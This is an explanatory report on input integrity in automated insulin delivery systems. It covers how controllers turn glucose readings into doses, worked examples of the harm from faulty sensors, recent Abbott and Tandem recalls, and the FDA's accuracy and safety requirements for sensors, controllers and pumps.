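# Input integrity in automated insulin delivery and other medical devices that act on sensor data

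## How does an automated insulin delivery system turn a glucose reading into a dose?

Automated insulin delivery (AID) is a diabetes treatment in which a program uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the dose from an insulin pump automatically every few minutes. Older names for it are "closed loop" and "artificial pancreas". The first AID system to be approved was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, on September 28, 2016, according to the trial report *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (2025). The review *Comparative Effectiveness of Continuous Subcutaneous Insulin Infusion Versus Multiple Daily Injections* (2026) reports that the American Diabetes Association now recommends AID as the preferred way to deliver insulin to everyone with type 1 diabetes. Because nobody approves the individual doses, a wrong reading can become a wrong dose. The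 safety of the treatment therefore depends heavily on input integrity, meaning that the data reaching the dosing program are accurate, complete, current and really from the patient's own devices.

### The disease and the devices

In type 1 diabetes the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that helps the body's cells take up glucose from the blood, so people with the disease need to take insulin for the rest of their lives. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *What is the pancreas?* lists blindness, kidney failure and cardiovascular disease among the long-term results. Tight glucose control lowers the risk of some of these complications, as a landmark trial showed in 1993, but also makes low glucose more likely. *The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas* (2025) reports that even people who manage their diabetes actively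 often miss their targets, because the insulin they need varies so much with food, activity and daily life. In *Global type 1 diabetes prevalence, incidence, and mortality estimates 2025*, Ogle, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that 9.5 million people have type 1 diabetes and that there were 174,000 premature deaths in 2025.

An AID system automates part of the daily work of calculating insulin doses. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a small sensor under the skin with a transmitter attached, estimates glucose from the fluid between the cells, typically every one to five minutes. An insulin pump delivers rapid-acting insulin under the skin, both as basal insulin, the slow background supply, and as a bolus, a single larger dose for a meal or a correction. The controller is software that links the two and can run on the pump or on a phone. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines it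 as a device that calculates drug doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a connected pump to deliver them, and places it in a class of moderate-risk devices.

Some controllers calculate the dose with proportional-integral-derivative control, a method from industrial engineering that responds to how far glucose is from target now, how far it has been from target over time, and how fast it is moving. Most commercial systems use model predictive control, which forecasts glucose and chooses the dose that should bring it to target. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* that current systems commonly adjust insulin every 5 minutes, forecast 30 to 60 minutes ahead and aim for a glucose level between 87 and 180 mg/dL, depending on the system and the user's choice.

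### One cycle of the loop

The design documents of OpenAPS, an open-source system that people with diabetes build for themselves, describe a full cycle. Every five minutes, the program reads the newest CGM value and queries the pump for the current basal rate, recent boluses and the user's settings. If the query succeeds, the program projects where glucose is heading and compares the projection with the target. If the projection is too high, it calculates the temporary basal rate that would bring glucose down to target if it ran for 30 minutes. If the projection is too low, it calculates a reduced rate, which can be as low as zero. The program sends the command, waits for the pump to acknowledge it, and then queries the pump again to confirm that the new rate took effect. When the next cycle begins, the pump's record includes this command.

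Repeating the calculation matters as much as the calculation itself, because the effect of a slightly wrong dose shows up in later readings and the program can correct for it. This works well for small errors in the model but badly when the readings are wrong, because the program then has no accurate data to correct against.

### Why insulin is hard to automate

An insulin controller recovers from an overshoot much more slowly than a thermostat does, because both its glucose readings and the effects of its doses are delayed. Glucose in the fluid under the skin lags behind blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes, according to the review *Coming of age* (2016), so during a rapid rise or fall even a perfect sensor gives an out-of-date reading. Rapid-acting insulin then takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial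 Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. Loop, another open-source controller, models insulin as acting for six hours. A controller that waits for glucose to rise after a meal always responds late, which is the main reason most systems are "hybrid" and users still have to announce their meals.

No one can take insulin back once the pump has delivered it. The controller can only withhold the insulin that it would otherwise have given next, and the effect is small and slow. LoopKit's *Glucose Prediction*, the technical documentation of Loop, gives the example of a person with a basal rate of 1 unit (U) an hour and a correction factor of 50, meaning that one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. Stopping the pump for an hour should raise that person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, spread over the following six hours. Someone whose glucose is already falling fast needs to eat sugar, and must be awake to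 do so.

The two directions of error also cause harm over different timescales. Hypoglycemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), mostly from too much insulin or from exercise, is the greater short-term danger, while hyperglycemia (above 180 mg/dL) is the longer-term risk, according to the engineering paper *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (2016). Severe hypoglycemia can cause a seizure or coma, and repeated episodes can make a person less able to notice the next one. At night it is also linked to sudden unexpected death in people with type 1 diabetes, so the home trials pooled in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (2015) focused on the hours of sleep.

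Too little insulin can also become dangerous quickly, because pumps hold only rapid-acting insulin and a person whose pump stops has no long-acting insulin in the body. A 2026 case report, *Infusion‐Site MSSA as the Source of Confirmed Toxic Shock Syndrome*, notes that a kinked tube or an empty reservoir can lead within hours to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A controller that shut off insulin whenever a reading was in doubt could prevent an overdose but cause ketoacidosis instead.

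### What the controller takes on trust

Four kinds of input go into a dose.

The first is **glucose, as a value and as a trend**. Loop takes its trend from the last three readings. If they are 100, 103 and 106 mg/dL, the slope is 3 mg/dL per five minutes, and Loop carries that slope forward with a weight that falls to zero over 20 minutes. This adds about 6 mg/dL to the forecast. If the third reading is wrongly reported as 136, the slope becomes 18 and the same weights add 36. The 30 mg/dL error in one reading has then raised the forecast by about 60, half through the value and half through the trend, before any safety check applies.

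The controller then uses **pump history** to calculate insulin on board (IOB), the insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not finished acting. IOB stops the controller from dosing twice for the same high reading, but no sensor in the body measures it. If a tube has come loose, the pump may record insulin that the person never received, and the controller will hold back insulin as a result. The opposite error is worse, because if 2 U are missing from the record, the controller may give them again.

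**Carbohydrates** are the input that depends most on the user. Galeano and colleagues name one current commercial system that doesn't require counting them, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which takes the user's body weight at the start and then only a rough description of each meal. Users of other systems enter carbohydrates in grams, and people misjudge the amounts. If a person who needs 1 U for every 10 g and has a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per U enters 60 g but eats 30 g, the meal bolus is 3 U too large, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL. Loop reduces the effect of such errors by using changes in glucose after a meal to revise its estimate of how much carbohydrate the person has absorbed. This estimate relies on CGM readings, so Loop can count a false rise as absorbed carbohydrate.

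Finally, the system uses **personal settings**, which are the basal schedule, correction factor, insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, duration of insulin action and glucose target. The user and the clinic choose these and adjust them by experience. Loop's calculations treat the basal schedule as correct, although LoopKit says that basal settings are never exactly right. To compensate, the forecast compares the prediction from half an hour ago with the actual glucose readings and carries part of the difference forward for the next hour, so this correction also depends on the readings.

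The inputs are less independent than they appear in the list, because glucose readings are both an input and the check on most of the other inputs.

### A faulty sensor, worked through

OpenAPS publishes the simplest version of the dosing arithmetic, the same sum that the bolus calculator in an ordinary pump does:

projected glucose = current glucose − (correction factor × IOB)

If projected glucose is above target, the extra insulin is the difference between the two divided by the correction factor. For example, a person has a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, 0.5 U of insulin on board, a target of 120 mg/dL and a true glucose of 150 mg/dL. In one case the sensor correctly reads 150 mg/dL, and in the other it reads 210 mg/dL.

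| | Sensor reads 150 (correct) | Sensor reads 210 (60 too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall from insulin on board | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 |
| Projected glucose | 130 | 190 |
| Excess over target | 10 | 70 |
| Extra insulin | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 U | 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75 U |
| Where true glucose ends | 150 − 20 − 10 = 120 | 150 − 20 − 70 = 60 |

Although every step of the calculation is correct, the faulty sensor makes the extra dose seven times as large and takes a person who was in no danger down to 60 mg/dL, which is hypoglycemia. If the settings are right and the dose is delivered as calculated, true glucose ends below the target by exactly the amount the sensor reads too high.

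The same rule applies when the sensor reads too low, but the consequences are milder. If it read 90 instead of 150, the projection would be 70 and the formula would give a dose of minus 1.25 U. The controller cannot remove insulin, so it would withhold basal insulin for 75 minutes if the person gets 1 U an hour. True glucose would drift up to about 180, the top of the normal target range. This error would give the person a few hours of rather high glucose, whereas a reading 60 mg/dL too high could cause a seizure if other things also went wrong that night.

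The effect depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. A controller like OpenAPS would spread the 1.75 U over 30 minutes, so only about 0.3 U would go in before the next reading. If that reading were correct, the controller would cancel the rest of the extra insulin, and the error would have little effect. A sensor that stayed 60 mg/dL too high would hold the person's true glucose near 60 mg/dL. A sensor stuck at 210 mg/dL would be worst, because the reading would not fall as the insulin acted. The formula would keep replacing insulin as it wore off, holding 2.25 U on board while true glucose kept falling. Real controllers have dose limits that would have reduced the dose in the example, but the formula alone does not limit how far glucose can fall.

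### Four ways an input can fail

An input can be inaccurate, missing, stale or inauthentic. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) distinguishes more broadly between unintended failures and malicious attacks. The first three problems are mostly unintended failures.

An inaccurate reading comes from the right sensor at the right time but has the wrong value. Niu and Lam list causes including sensor noise, poor calibration and pressure. For example, a person who sleeps on the sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and produce a false low.

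If a glucose reading doesn't arrive, for instance because the radio link dropped, the controller can detect the gap and respond to it. Missing pump history is harder to detect, because the record looks the same whether a bolus was never given or was given but not recorded.

An accurate glucose reading can become wrong as it ages. If glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute, a 20-minute-old reading is 60 mg/dL too high, the same error as in the example above but without a sensor fault. Commands can also go stale. OpenAPS checks the pump's reservoir and delivery history just before it gives a small automatic bolus, partly to avoid acting on an old recommendation a second time.

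An input is authentic if it came unaltered from the patient's own device. Someone may forge an input or change it on the way, but an input can also be inauthentic by accident, if a phone picks up the sensor of another person in the house.

Accuracy and authenticity are separate properties of a glucose reading. A sensor under pressure can send an authentic reading that is wrong. A forged reading may happen to match the patient's true glucose, but it is still a serious failure because whoever sent it can send a different one next. The two problems need different remedies. Cryptography can establish that a message came from a particular transmitter and that nobody changed it, but not that the transmitter's sensor was working. A better sensor does not protect against forged messages.

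The controller receives only the number. A reading of 210 could result from a meal, a failing sensor, a delay in the radio link or a forgery, and the formula gives 1.75 U in every case. To tell these apart, the system needs more information, such as a time stamp, proof of the sender, a fingertip measurement, or a record of how glucose was changing ten minutes earlier. Its designers also have to decide in advance what the pump should do when these conflict.

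## What harm have false readings and false alarms done in devices on the market?

Glucose sensors are usually slightly wrong, and an AID system copes with most of that error. The serious harm on the public record comes mainly from sensors that stayed wrong for a long time and pumps that stopped delivering insulin because they wrongly detected a fault. Most of the evidence comes from six recalls between July 2024 and November 2026. Two were by Abbott, which makes the FreeStyle Libre sensors, and four by Tandem Diabetes Care, whose pumps run the Control-IQ controller. All six faults were accidental and arose in the patient's own devices, so authenticity checks would not have prevented them. Security weaknesses have led to separate recalls.

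### Ordinary sensor error

Researchers measure a CGM's accuracy by comparing its readings with blood samples taken at the same time. They express each difference as a percentage of the blood value, ignoring whether the reading is too high or too low, and average the percentages to get the mean absolute relative difference (MARD). If blood glucose is 150 mg/dL, a reading of either 135 or 165 counts as a 10% error.

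Recent studies find average errors of around 10%. In *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety* (2026), 71 people with diabetes wore one Yuwell CT3 sensor on the arm and another on the abdomen for 14 days. The researchers paired 8,174 readings with blood values and found an average difference of 9.1% (the mean absolute relative difference, or MARD). Of these readings, 91.7% were within 20% of the blood value (or within 20 mg/dL when glucose was low), and 98.2% were within 30%.

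About 65% of the individual sensors had a MARD below 10%, but 9.1% had one above 20%. This spread matters more than the average because a person wears the same sensor for up to two weeks, and a lasting error does far more harm than a brief one. If a sensor always reads 20% too high, a controller aiming for 120 mg/dL will hold the reading at 120 and true glucose at 100. With a target of 87 mg/dL, the lowest that Galeano and colleagues give for current systems, true glucose would be about 73, just above hypoglycemia. The error would go unnoticed until exercise or a miscounted meal pushed glucose into hypoglycemia.

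It is less clear how often an individual sensor reads consistently high or consistently low. *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* (2025), a hospital study of FreeStyle Libre 2 and 3 sensors in people with diabetes emergencies, found that 50.5% of readings were above the bedside blood value and 49.5% below it. That rules out a general bias in the product, but individual sensors could still have been biased in opposite directions. Sensors in the study were least accurate on the first day, with a MARD of 13.6%, compared with 10.4% afterwards.

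The same study found larger percentage errors at low glucose, 13.9% below 70 mg/dL compared with 7.7% above 250. The low-range errors are small in absolute terms (13.9% of 60 is about 8 mg/dL), but so is the difference between a safe value and a dangerous one. Evidence is thinnest in this range, with only 65 of the study's 1,498 pairs below 70. *Accuracy and reliability of a continuous glucose monitoring system* (van Baal, Raess and colleagues, 2025) adds 464 pairs from 92 people with low glucose, but only 13 of those people had diabetes and were taking insulin. The others had an insulin-producing tumor or were having a hospital test that deliberately lowers glucose.

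The most common kind of CGM contains an enzyme that reacts with glucose, and the sensor measures the small electric current that results. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (2026), a review, lists several causes of inaccurate readings, including loss of the enzyme, calibration drift, and interference from paracetamol (acetaminophen), high-dose vitamin C and salicylic acid. It also lists pressure from sleeping on the sensor, which reduces blood flow around it.

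*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (2026), a case report about a child using an AID system, describes the effects of such false lows. Pressure on the sensor, or sometimes local cooling, produced a low reading, and the controller reduced or suspended insulin. After the pressure ended and the reading recovered, the child's true glucose often rose too high, possibly because of the withheld insulin. Several times the child's caregivers had to step in to bring it down. In LoopKit's example, an hour without basal insulin adds 50 mg/dL, so a two-hour false low would add about 100.

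No one knows how often this happens. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (2025), a review of alarms in children and adolescents, describes pressure on the sensor as a frequent cause of unwanted low-glucose alarms, but adds that the number of CGM alarms the average child gets is unknown. Lost signals also have no published rate, though they are common enough for manufacturers to work on. Dexcom's *Are there any connectivity improvements with the Tandem Mobi System* describes software updates from Tandem meant to reduce brief disconnections between Tandem pumps and Dexcom's G7 sensors.

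### Two recalls of Abbott sensors

On July 24, 2024, Abbott recalled three lots of FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors after finding that a small number of them could give readings that were too high. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* reports two injuries and no deaths. A falsely high reading leads to insulin the person does not need, and the notice warns of seizures, coma and death. In 2019, a user of an unauthorized AID system suffered an overdose of this kind. Abbott told customers to throw the affected sensors away and replaced them for free.

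The second recall involved the opposite error and far more reported harm. On November 24, 2025, Abbott wrote to customers that certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, low readings over an extended period could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. Customers could check whether a sensor was affected by entering its serial number on a website, and Abbott again sent free replacements. The notice lists the affected lots but not the total number of sensors.

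The recall for false lows has the longer list of injuries, even though false highs are usually the greater short-term danger. One reason may be that a person can respond to a false low by both eating sugar and skipping insulin. If someone needs 1 U for every 10 g of carbohydrate and has a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, eating 15 g of sugar to treat a low that isn't there raises glucose by 60 mg/dL. Eating a 60 g meal without the 6 U bolus raises it by another 240 mg/dL. If the sensor keeps reading low, the person may do the same at the next meal.

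An AID system would not remove this risk. With the same false readings, the controller would withhold insulin and the low-glucose alarm would prompt the user to eat. If the sensor steadily read 60 mg/dL too low, the controller would hold true glucose 60 mg/dL above target, which is unhealthy but not an emergency. A sensor that read low enough to keep the pump switched off would be much more dangerous, because the user could develop ketoacidosis.

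In both recalls, Abbott advised people to check with a fingerstick when a reading did not match their symptoms or expectations. This advice is sound, but it only helps people who already suspect the reading, and glucose that has been rising slowly for a day or two may not cause noticeable symptoms. Abbott intends these sensors to replace fingersticks for most treatment decisions, so people don't normally take the second measurement that would expose the fault.

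### Good readings, badly handled

Two of Tandem's recalls involved pumps that mishandled sensor data. The first was over version 7.9 of the software for its t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps. When a pump loses its connection to the sensor and then regains it, the software estimates the glucose trend from one reading before the gap and one after. If glucose was 280 mg/dL before a 20-minute gap and 260 after it, the trend is a fall of 5 mg/dL every five minutes. Version 7.9 miscalculated the trend whenever either reading was above 255 mg/dL, which could cause the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin.

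The FDA's records do not give the size of the error, but Loop's calculation suggests why a wrong trend matters. A slope that is wrong by 15 mg/dL per five minutes shifts Loop's forecast by about 30 mg/dL, which changes the dose by about 0.75 U at a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit. This is only a rough guide because Tandem's controller does its own calculation.

The defect appeared only when two ordinary events, a lost connection and high glucose, coincided, so testing either condition alone would have missed it. Tandem seems to have caught it before many people had the software. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 63 units, and its *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 85. On February 28, 2025, Tandem phoned every affected customer and told them to turn off Control-IQ+,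 the automatic dosing feature. Their pumps then kept delivering insulin at preset rates, without using the trend.

Tandem began the other recall on August 5, 2025. RegDataLab (2025), a website that reproduces FDA enforcement entries, lists the cause as a defect in software versions 7.9.0.1 and 7.10.1. The defect could cause pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor to deliver an unexpected automatic correction bolus, with a risk of hypoglycemia. The entry does not specify whether the software misjudged the glucose value, the trend or the timing. It covers 122,958 units and includes earlier editions of the user guide, so a revised guide was probably part of the remedy.

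The FDA put the first of these defects in Class I, its most serious recall category, and the second in Class II, which is for products whose likely harm is temporary or reversible. The Class I recall covered 148 pumps, and the Class II recall covered more than 800 times as many. The FDA bases a recall's class on how badly the fault could hurt one person, not on how many people are exposed to it.

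### Pumps that stopped without a real fault

An insulin pump also checks its own parts. The results are inputs too, and a false result can change the dose, in these cases to zero.

The Tandem Mobi, a small insulin pump that the user operates from a phone, has a vibration motor that lets the user feel alerts as well as hear them. If the pump's software detects an out-of-range electric current through this motor, the pump declares "Malfunction 12", stops delivering insulin and disconnects from the sensor and the phone app. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, some software versions could detect a motor failure when there wasn't one. Because the vibration motor plays no part in moving insulin, this error could shut down a pump that was otherwise able to deliver.

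There is some logic in stopping the pump, because a pump that cannot alert its user cannot warn of an empty cartridge or a blocked tube. Tandem's t:slim X2 behaves similarly when the fault is real. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for certain t:slim X2 pumps describes faulty speaker wiring that could also stop insulin delivery. But when the check wrongly reports a fault, the user loses the insulin, the glucose display and the app all at once, with no safety benefit.

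According to RegDataLab, the recall affected 17,745 Mobi pumps. Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by November 4, 2025. On October 6 it had offered a software update that users could install through the phone app, and it told them to keep a backup method of delivering insulin at hand because the malfunction could occur at any time.

False blockage alarms on the same pump have been linked to many more injuries. Pumps sound an alarm when they detect a blockage in the insulin's path. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report of the agency's announcement, explains that certain Mobi pumps could detect a blockage where none existed and then suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

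An alarm that takes a few seconds to clear can do this much damage because the user may be asleep or may have stopped paying attention. In LoopKit's example, six hours of suspended insulin overnight would eventually raise blood glucose by about 300 mg/dL. Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Beat Alarm Burnout* warns that people who get too many notifications may start to ignore or silence them, and that a late response can be life-threatening if insulin has stopped. A false blockage alarm therefore interrupts insulin and also makes the user less likely to respond promptly to the next alarm, which may be real.

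Tandem asked customers to return certain Mobi pumps and sent new instructions to owners of all the others. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies the FDA's entry, dates the recall to November 11, 2026, and lists worldwide distribution but not the number of pumps.

### How far the figures can be trusted

| Fault | Year of recall | Units affected | Serious injuries reported | Deaths reported |
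|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 reads too high | 2024 | three lots, no total | 2 (listed as "injuries") | 0 |
| Tandem software misjudges trends across gaps | 2025 | 148 | no figure | no figure |
| Tandem software gives unexpected correction bolus with G7 | 2025 | 122,958 | no figure | no figure |
| Mobi false motor failure | 2025 | 17,745 | 4 | 0 |
| Libre 3 and 3 Plus read too low | 2025–26 | listed by lot, no total | 860 | 7 |
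| Mobi false blockage alarms | 2026 | no figure | 1,248 | 0 |

Only one row gives both the number of devices and the number of injuries. The FDA's enforcement entries usually give device quantities but not injuries, while its safety notices give injuries but often identify the product only by lot or model. "No figure" in the injury column therefore does not mean that nobody was hurt.

Only the row for false motor failures has both figures, which give about one reported serious injury for every 4,400 pumps. Even this is a poor estimate of risk. The FDA cleared the Mobi in 2023, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, so some people had worn one for much longer than others. A proper rate would need the number of days people wore the affected pumps and a way to find unreported injuries. Without these, the table cannot show that false lows are more dangerous than false highs, or that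 false blockage alarms are 300 times worse than false motor failures.

The injuries in the table are also associated with a fault, not necessarily caused by it. People who depend on insulin have severe high and low blood glucose even when their equipment works, so someone who developed ketoacidosis during an infection while wearing a recalled sensor could be among the 860. To establish the cause, an investigator would need to compare the sensor's reading with a blood measurement from the same time, and many people will not have taken one. Publicity can also inflate the total, because a person who learns in November that a sensor was faulty may report a bad night from September.

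Other errors push the total down. Manufacturers compile these counts from the complaints they receive, so a company that handles complaints badly will have a low count. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Beta Bionics, the maker of the iLet, over its handling of complaints about severe low and high glucose, MedTech Dive reported. Events that nobody connects to the device will also be missing from the count.

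The Libre figures are also hard to apply to automated dosing. Many Libre users inject insulin by hand, and the harm the FDA describes runs through their own decisions about food and insulin. Some of the people affected did have a connected pump, since the notice explains how to find the serial number on one, but it does not divide the injuries between the two groups. The 860 injuries are good reason to take a persistent sensor fault seriously, but they are poor evidence on whether a controller would have made matters better or worse. A controller would have responded to each false low more consistently than a person does, but it could not have suspected that something was off, as a person might.

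The blockage alarms raise the opposite problem, because the harm from false alarms has been counted but the benefit of real ones has not. Real blockages can cause ketoacidosis, so patients could also be harmed if the pump had no alarm. Judging whether the alarm was too sensitive would require knowing how many real blockages it caught for each false alarm.

The official account can also change, because the FDA opens a recall record when a company begins a correction and may revise its finding on the cause until the recall ends. The agency often classifies a recall weeks after the company's letter. It took ten weeks to put the second Abbott recall in Class I, although it had published an early alert eight days after the letter.

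Recalls also leave out most ordinary errors. A company can recall a production lot, a software version or a faulty part because many devices share the same defect, but it has nothing to recall when one sensor in eleven happens to perform poorly, or when a child rolls onto the arm wearing the sensor at night. The child in the case report had repeated glucose swings, several of which caregivers had to correct by hand, but none of these events would appear in recall records.

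## What do regulators require of the sensor, the controller and the pump?

In the United States, the sensor, the controller and the pump of an AID system must each meet separate federal requirements. The sensor requirements include numerical limits on error, which *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* (Torimoto and Okada, 2026) describes as the strictest in the world. European law sets no numerical limits for sensors, and several devices with poor accuracy have reached patients there. Even the American limits apply to a type of device before it goes on sale, so they give only partial assurance about any single reading.

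### From one device to three

The FDA originally treated an AID system as one high-risk device, according to *Interoperability in Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* (Novacheck, Burnett and Brinson, 2019), a paper by American product liability lawyers. One company, or several with contracts between them, submitted the whole system for approval, and its parts worked only with each other. This kind of approval often takes two to three years.

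In 2018 and 2019 the FDA created separate device types for the sensor, the controller and the pump. By law, a new type of device starts in Class III, the highest-risk category. Its maker can ask the FDA to move it to Class II, and the agency agrees if it can write requirements for every device of that type, called "special controls", that make it reasonably safe and effective. Later manufacturers only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in a review that often takes 90 to 180 days.

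| Part | FDA's name for the class | Regulation | First device | Date granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | integrated continuous glucose monitoring system (iCGM) | 21 CFR 862.1355 | Dexcom G6 | March 27, 2018 |
| Pump | alternate controller enabled infusion pump | 21 CFR 880.5730 | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 14, 2019 |
| Controller | interoperable automated glycemic controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 | Tandem Control-IQ | December 13, 2019 |

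### How wrong a sensor may be

To get clearance for a sensor, a manufacturer must run a clinical study that pairs the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood glucose. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) groups the pairs by sensor reading and sets a minimum share in each group that must be close to the blood value.

| Sensor reading | Close to blood glucose | Share required | Outer limit | Share required |
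|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | within 15 mg/dL | over 85% | within 40 mg/dL | over 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | within 15% | over 70% | within 40% | over 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | within 15% | over 80% | within 40% | over 99% |
| All readings | within 20% | over 87% | | |

The FDA applies these shares to the lower 95% confidence bound, roughly the lowest true share consistent with the study's data, so a sensor's observed share must be slightly higher. With 1,000 independent pairs, a sensor would need about 88.7% of its readings within 20% to show that the true share is above 87%.

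A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If 87% of them are within 20% of blood glucose, about 37 are not. For a person whose blood glucose is 150 mg/dL, those 37 readings would be below 120 or above 180. Scattered through the day, they would do little harm, but in a row they would last about three hours, long enough for the pump to deliver a full wrong dose. Both cases count the same under the 87% rule, because it pools readings from everyone in the study.

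Pooling can also hide bad sensors among good ones. The Yuwell CT3 did well on a slightly easier version of this test, with 91.7% of readings within 20%, even though about one sensor in eleven was poor. It does not have FDA clearance and might fail the other rules.

The outer limits are wide enough to allow the faulty reading in the worked example at the start of this report, in which a sensor read 210 mg/dL when the true value was 150, an error of exactly 40%. Almost a fifth of readings above 180 mg/dL may be wrong by more than 15%, so a sensor could produce errors like this one fairly often and still pass. If a sensor always read 39% too high, a controller aiming for 120 mg/dL would hold true glucose at about 86, and one aiming for 87 would hold it at about 63.

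Two further rules allow no exceptions. When the sensor reads below 70, no paired blood value in the study may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, no paired blood value may be below 70. These rules exclude the most dangerous contradictions, such as a high reading that leads a controller to dose insulin in someone who is already hypoglycemic. A reading of 175 in a person at 60 breaks neither rule, though it counts against the 1% allowance for errors over 40%.

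The limits on trends are looser. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling faster than 2 mg/dL per minute, and the same limit applies in reverse. A sensor could show a flat line while glucose fell by 3 mg/dL per minute, or 60 mg/dL in 20 minutes, without breaking this rule. The accuracy limits would rule out some of these cases, because the sensor's value would soon be wrong. Torimoto and Okada argue that errors in the trend can matter more than errors in a single value, since they lead people to miss an approaching low or to correct a rise that isn't happening.

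Grouping pairs by the sensor's reading has a subtler weakness. If a person's blood glucose is 60 and the sensor reads 95, the pair counts in the middle band, not among the lows. A study with 10,000 pairs in the middle band could contain about 80 errors of this size and still pass. If blood glucose was below 70 in only 500 of the study's pairs, the sensor would have badly missed about one low in six. The FDA partly makes up for this by requiring the label to report accuracy by blood glucose range, including below 54 mg/dL, and to state how many alerts were false or missed, but it sets no pass mark for those figures.

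Westgard QC, a company that advises laboratories on quality control, objects in *CGM quality, compromised?* that most minimum requirements for CGMs fall below "3 sigma", the usual minimum for laboratory tests. Sigma is the number of standard deviations that fit between a method's average result and the largest error allowed. If a sensor's errors follow a bell curve with no bias, having 87% of readings within 20% of the reference value works out at about 1.5 sigma. The comparison is fairer for errors that last than for isolated ones, where it is a little unfair because a controller that gets 288 readings a day can recover from one bad reading and a doctor with a single laboratory result cannot.

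Beyond overall accuracy, the manufacturer must show that the sensor performs consistently over the whole wear period, performs acceptably in the presence of common drugs and foods, and leaves no gaps in the data long enough to stop a connected device from working. The sensor must prevent use past its approved life. The manufacturer also needs checks during production and before release, and a strategy for secure transmission, which the next section covers.

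### What the controller and pump must do

The FDA's rules for the controller are much more general than its rules for the sensor. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains no numerical limit on dosing error and uses the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" ten times. The manufacturer proposes a design and supports it with clinical data and software tests, and the agency decides whether it is good enough. This makes sense for products that calculate doses in different ways, but an outsider cannot tell from the regulation how a controller will behave when something goes wrong.

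The duties that protect the inputs are fairly specific about what the controller must achieve:

- It may take glucose readings only from sensors cleared as iCGMs, and may send commands only to pumps in the matching class, unless the FDA accepts another device.
- It must authenticate each connected device when pairing with it, and exchange information such as battery level, insulin remaining, the sensor's remaining life and error conditions.
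- It must keep operating safely when data arrive outside the specified bounds.
- Therapy must stay safe when communication drops, and also when it returns. The manufacturer has to test how the system handles commands, malfunctions and blockages during the gap.
- It must keep a record of commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and users' responses to them, and connections made or lost, so that someone can audit them later.

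Clearance as an iCGM does not by itself make a sensor suitable for automated dosing. The FDA has one product code for iCGMs that are "not intended to be used with automated insulin dosing (AID) systems" and another for those that may feed such systems. Whether an AID system may use a reading also depends on how the reading reaches it. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) for the Dexcom G7 covers a service that passes readings to other software through the cloud, and excludes that service from use by AID systems. An AID system may therefore be allowed to use a G7 reading received over another connection but not the same reading received through the cloud service.

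The pump has many of the same duties, set out in the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022). It must authenticate the controller, handle out-of-bounds data safely and keep its own log, including all the insulin it delivers. If it loses contact with the controller, it must have a safe fallback, such as returning to a preprogrammed delivery rate. These requirements give some protection against a faulty controller, but the pump has no glucose reading of its own to check commands against.

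The pump must also detect hazards such as blockages within a clinically relevant time, and its label must state the longest delay before an alarm. The regulation does not require the label to give the rate of false blockage alarms, though sensor labels must report false alerts. That rate would probably be useful, since 1,248 serious injuries have been linked to false blockage alarms on the Tandem Mobi.

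### Approved in advance

The scheme assumes that if the FDA has approved a type of sensor, and the controller has confirmed that it is connected to one, the readings are good enough to dose from. This is a reasonable way to keep out products of unknown quality, and it lets companies build compatible parts without a new approval for every combination. It works less well when an individual sensor differs from the ones in the study.

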